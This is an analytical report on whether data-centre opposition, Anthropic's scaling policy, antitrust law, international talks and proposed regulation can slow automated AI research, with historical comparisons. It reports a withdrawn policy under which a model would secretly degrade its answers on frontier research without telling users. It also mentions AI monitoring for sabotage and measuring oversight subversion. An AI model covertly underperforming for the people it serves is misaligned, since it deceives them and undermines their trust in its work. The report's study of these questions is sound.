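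Other counts are lower or measure something else. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that a tracker called Relae found 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion in the same three months. Local governments refused seven of them and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts delayed as well as blocked projects, and found 75 worth about $130 billion between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that this count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

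Nobody has published what share of planned computing capacity has been cancelled, but spending gives a rough idea. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* values the American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030 at about $3 trillion. The cancellations come to roughly 9% of that. They equal about a third of what the largest technology companies expect to invest this year, but that comparison exaggerates the loss because developers would have spread the cancelled spending over several years.

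A loss of this size costs little time while computing power grows as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 3.75-fold a year. The table converts a share of lost computing power into the time needed to make it up:

| Scenario | Share lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations so far in 2026 | 9% | 26 days |
| Developers also cancel half of the roughly $1 trillion of projects that now face opposition | 25% | 79 days |
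| States that want a pause block everything planned there | 40% | 141 days |

These estimates probably overstate the delays, because existing data centres keep running and developers can build some of the lost capacity elsewhere. But opposition that grew every year would cause more than a single delay. If it cut yearly growth in computing power from 3.75-fold to 2.5-fold, a 50-fold increase would take 4.3 years instead of 3.

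The 40% in the last row comes from Stock and Thornton (2026), *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity...*, written after the November midterm elections. By August, more than 500 towns and counties had blocked or restricted data centres, according to Stan (2026), *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*. Texas began to require more disclosure from developers before they build, according to Combs (2026), *Texas to slow down data centre construction amid AI boom*. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections for residents. A quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the US is in Texas, according to Bickerton (2026), *Texas hits brakes on data centers*.

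Most of these measures are intended as delays. New York's governor halted new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes officials elsewhere using moratoriums to gain time to write rules, sometimes before anyone has proposed a project. The effect on AI would come late. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that most projects aimed at 2027 are already progressing and that those planned for 2028 and after face greater risk.

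Local opposition can slow only the loops that depend on new hardware, and a shortage of new chips would give developers more reason to improve their software instead.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

A software loop depends mainly on decisions inside the AI company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy that took effect in July, describes in unusual detail when the company's own progress should trigger extra precautions. Anthropic can cross the policy's threshold for automated research in either of two ways.

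1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. Progress shows "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to further acceleration.

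Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The July version also clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset the growing difficulty of research. For example, AI tools might keep progress at its old speed when it would otherwise have fallen to half that, making it twice as fast as it would be without them. The company reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.

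It is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the policy leaves that decision to the company. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace is just below the threshold of two, with a margin of error that extends well above and below it. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

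Outside reviewers have influenced how Anthropic describes its risks. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In August, Anthropic rated the risk "low", but with less conviction because its best tests had saturated, according to a security blogger's reading in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR had no power to hold back a model in either case.

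### What the threshold obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic does not have to pause when a model crosses the threshold. If it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on such a model, it must give outside experts a nearly complete copy and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company also plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for sabotage. It also planned unconventional security research, which it says it had launched by April.

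The policy sets a much higher standard for the industry as a whole. It says every developer with such a model should make a strong argument that neither hostile states nor malicious insiders could steal and misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet this standard if other developers do not.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

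The first promise can slow the industry only by about the length of the company's lead. A company three months ahead could wait three months before a competitor caught up and the obligation lapsed. The second promise matters only once every competitor is already careful. Neither covers a close race in which some companies are careless, which is what most worries people who want a slowdown.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to stop training if a model reached a danger threshold and the company could not be certain of its safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said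 that this situation had not yet arisen.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically mentioned doing so if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is a fair answer to the charge of a broken promise, but it also means that the old pledge was a weak constraint, because the company could withdraw it just when it became hard to keep. Anthropic has since changed its definition of the research threshold twice, in April and July, as its models approached it. The company published both changes, and each may have been an improvement, but it could not so easily revise a threshold set by a regulator.

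### Limits on what customers can do with a model

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to stop its model Claude Fable 5 from speeding up other companies' research. In the model's system card (a document describing its abilities and risks), quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at frontier model development, including work on training infrastructure and chip design. It would do this without telling the user, for example by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of its traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

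A limit on a small share of traffic could still have mattered, because few organisations build frontier models. But many researchers objected to a model that might secretly give them worse answers, and Anthropic soon backed down.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that Anthropic continued to use the model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the company with the best model wants a slowdown, it should ban itself from using that model for such work and let everyone else use it. In his view, Anthropic's approach would continue to advance frontier AI while increasing the company's advantage over others. Howard himself opposes a slowdown and would rather spread the technology widely.

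His criticism is sound, because a limit that applies only to outsiders doesn't slow the leading company's own loop. It would mostly shift progress to Anthropic. But Howard's alternative would not stop the frontier from advancing, as he claimed it would. A rival could use the best model to build a better one and become the new leader. The ban would then apply to the rival, and the old leader could use the rival's model to catch up. Progress would continue this way, though perhaps more slowly than it does now.

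### Agreements between companies and between countries

A joint slowdown would keep careful companies from falling behind, but competitors can get into legal trouble by agreeing to hold back. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

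Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and no company had visibly slowed down. The suit could still discourage companies from discussing specifics, such as how long to wait between models. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same pace on everyone would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not need an agreement of their own.

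No national law would bind developers abroad. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). At a second meeting in November, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he gave no details. The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

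None of these commitments limits how fast either country's companies may automate research. An incident channel could make a later agreement easier to reach, because the two governments would have some practice sharing bad news.

### Two technologies that institutions slowed

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to its risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned that agreement into detailed guidelines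 in 1976.

The moratorium delayed a short list of experiments by a year or two and redirected research towards safer laboratories and weakened bacteria, but it didn't stop the technology. Scientists had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

Researchers kept to the pause partly because few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, and most of those relied on public grants. The pause was also narrow and had a clear next step, so researchers lost little by waiting. Restraint became harder once there was a commercial prize. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work.

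Nuclear power slowed down much more. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s but later cancelled every one ordered after 1973. Regulators changed safety requirements while plants were under construction, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and each change added cost and time. Local authorities could also refuse to cooperate, as Suffolk County on Long Island did when it would not help plan an evacuation for the nearly finished Shoreham plant. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

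Institutions were only part of the cause. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and coal plants could supply the power instead, so a utility that cancelled a reactor often saved money. Other countries kept building reactors. France built more than 50 in the same period and came to get most of its electricity from them. In the United States, new construction nearly stopped for decades, but existing plants kept running.

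The next table compares these cases with the two parts of AI development that institutions might slow:

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | American nuclear power | AI data centres | AI research inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the work? | Mostly, because scientists published it | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Can someone withhold what it needs? | Yes, public grants | Yes, licences and local cooperation | Yes, permits and grid connections | Not while it uses chips the company has |
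| Does stopping cost the builder much? | Little at first | Often less than finishing | A lot, while demand is high | A lot, while rivals continue |
| Can the work move elsewhere? | With difficulty | To other countries | To other towns, states and countries | Almost anywhere with enough chips |

Data centres, like reactors, are large, visible and easy for neighbours to oppose. The main difference is that demand for data centres is stronger, so developers have more reason to look for another site when one is blocked. If AI revenue disappointed investors, that reason would weaken, and local opposition might hold back data centres as it did reactors.

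Only a few companies work at the frontier of AI research, an advantage for restraint that biology also had in 1974. But these companies keep their methods secret and have a great deal of money at stake. They might also fear an antitrust suit if they asked competitors to wait, a risk Berg and his colleagues didn't face. Most of the conditions that made restraint hold in the earlier cases are therefore missing from the fastest part of the AI loop, although governments could create some of them.

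### Proposals for rules on automated research

Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, propose that governments prioritize seeing how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. They want governments to do this early because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow to keep up with a rapid acceleration.

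To improve visibility, they suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also want companies to report incidents and explain how they decide to expand a new model's internal use. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an earlier paper by Chan and a different group, proposes further measures, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. Ord proposes making companies report generation times, which limit how fast a loop can run.

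Reporting wouldn't slow AI research by itself, but officials can't enforce a limit on work they can't see. Reporting would make AI research visible, as the biologists' work was during their pause.

Chan and colleagues suggest constraints such as conditions for further development, a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. A limit on capability gains would act on the pace most directly, but it would need a reliable measure of capability, and companies' best tests are saturating.

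An independent evaluation before a company may use a new model internally would be easier to define. It would also bite harder as the loop got faster. Suppose each round of improvement raises capability by 20%, and the evaluation adds two months to every round:

| Length of a round without evaluation | Yearly growth without evaluation | Yearly growth with evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
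| One month | 8.9-fold | 2.1-fold |

The evaluation barely slows growth while rounds of improvement are long, but it removes most of the growth once they are short. A company could reduce the effect by working on the next model during the wait, though it would have to use its older AI systems. It could also group improvements together and submit them less often, but officials would then evaluate bigger jumps in capability, which might be more dangerous than small ones.

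Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except one it favoured. They also suggest preparing ways to verify international agreements, since a country that slowed its own companies would want proof that others were doing the same.

Their remaining proposals are for the case where an explosion happens anyway. Governments would use AI to speed up their work, write emergency plans, and help the public and civil society detect unlawful uses of AI. These measures would in effect give people more time, because responding twice as fast helps an institution about as much as halving the pace of change.

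### Evidence that an institution had changed the pace

Cancelled projects are poor evidence of a slowdown in AI, because developers often have other sites in mind. A better test would compare the computing capacity that came into use each year with what companies had planned, in states with a moratorium and elsewhere. If Texas lost five gigawatts under a moratorium and other places gained five, the moratorium would have moved the data centres without slowing AI. If total capacity fell short of plans and companies trained their next models later or with less computing power, local opposition would have slowed the hardware loop.

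The clearest evidence that a company policy slows the loop would be a finished model that the company delayed using because of the policy. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports any decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports. A future report might show that Anthropic had a model ready in March but did not use it for research until May because reviewers had found its safeguards inadequate. A delay caused by a failed training run would not count as evidence.

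If a law applied to only some companies, researchers could compare them with the rest to see whether it slowed the loop. If rounds lengthened from four months to six at the regulated companies but stayed at four elsewhere, the law would be the likely cause. If rounds lengthened everywhere, a shortage of chips would be a more plausible explanation. Researchers would also have to measure the gain from each round, because a company that improved its models by 31% every six months would progress about as fast as one that improved them by 20% every four.

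Even a real slowdown at one company might not slow the frontier much. If the leader paused for six months and a rival three months behind kept working, the pause would delay the frontier by at most about three months.
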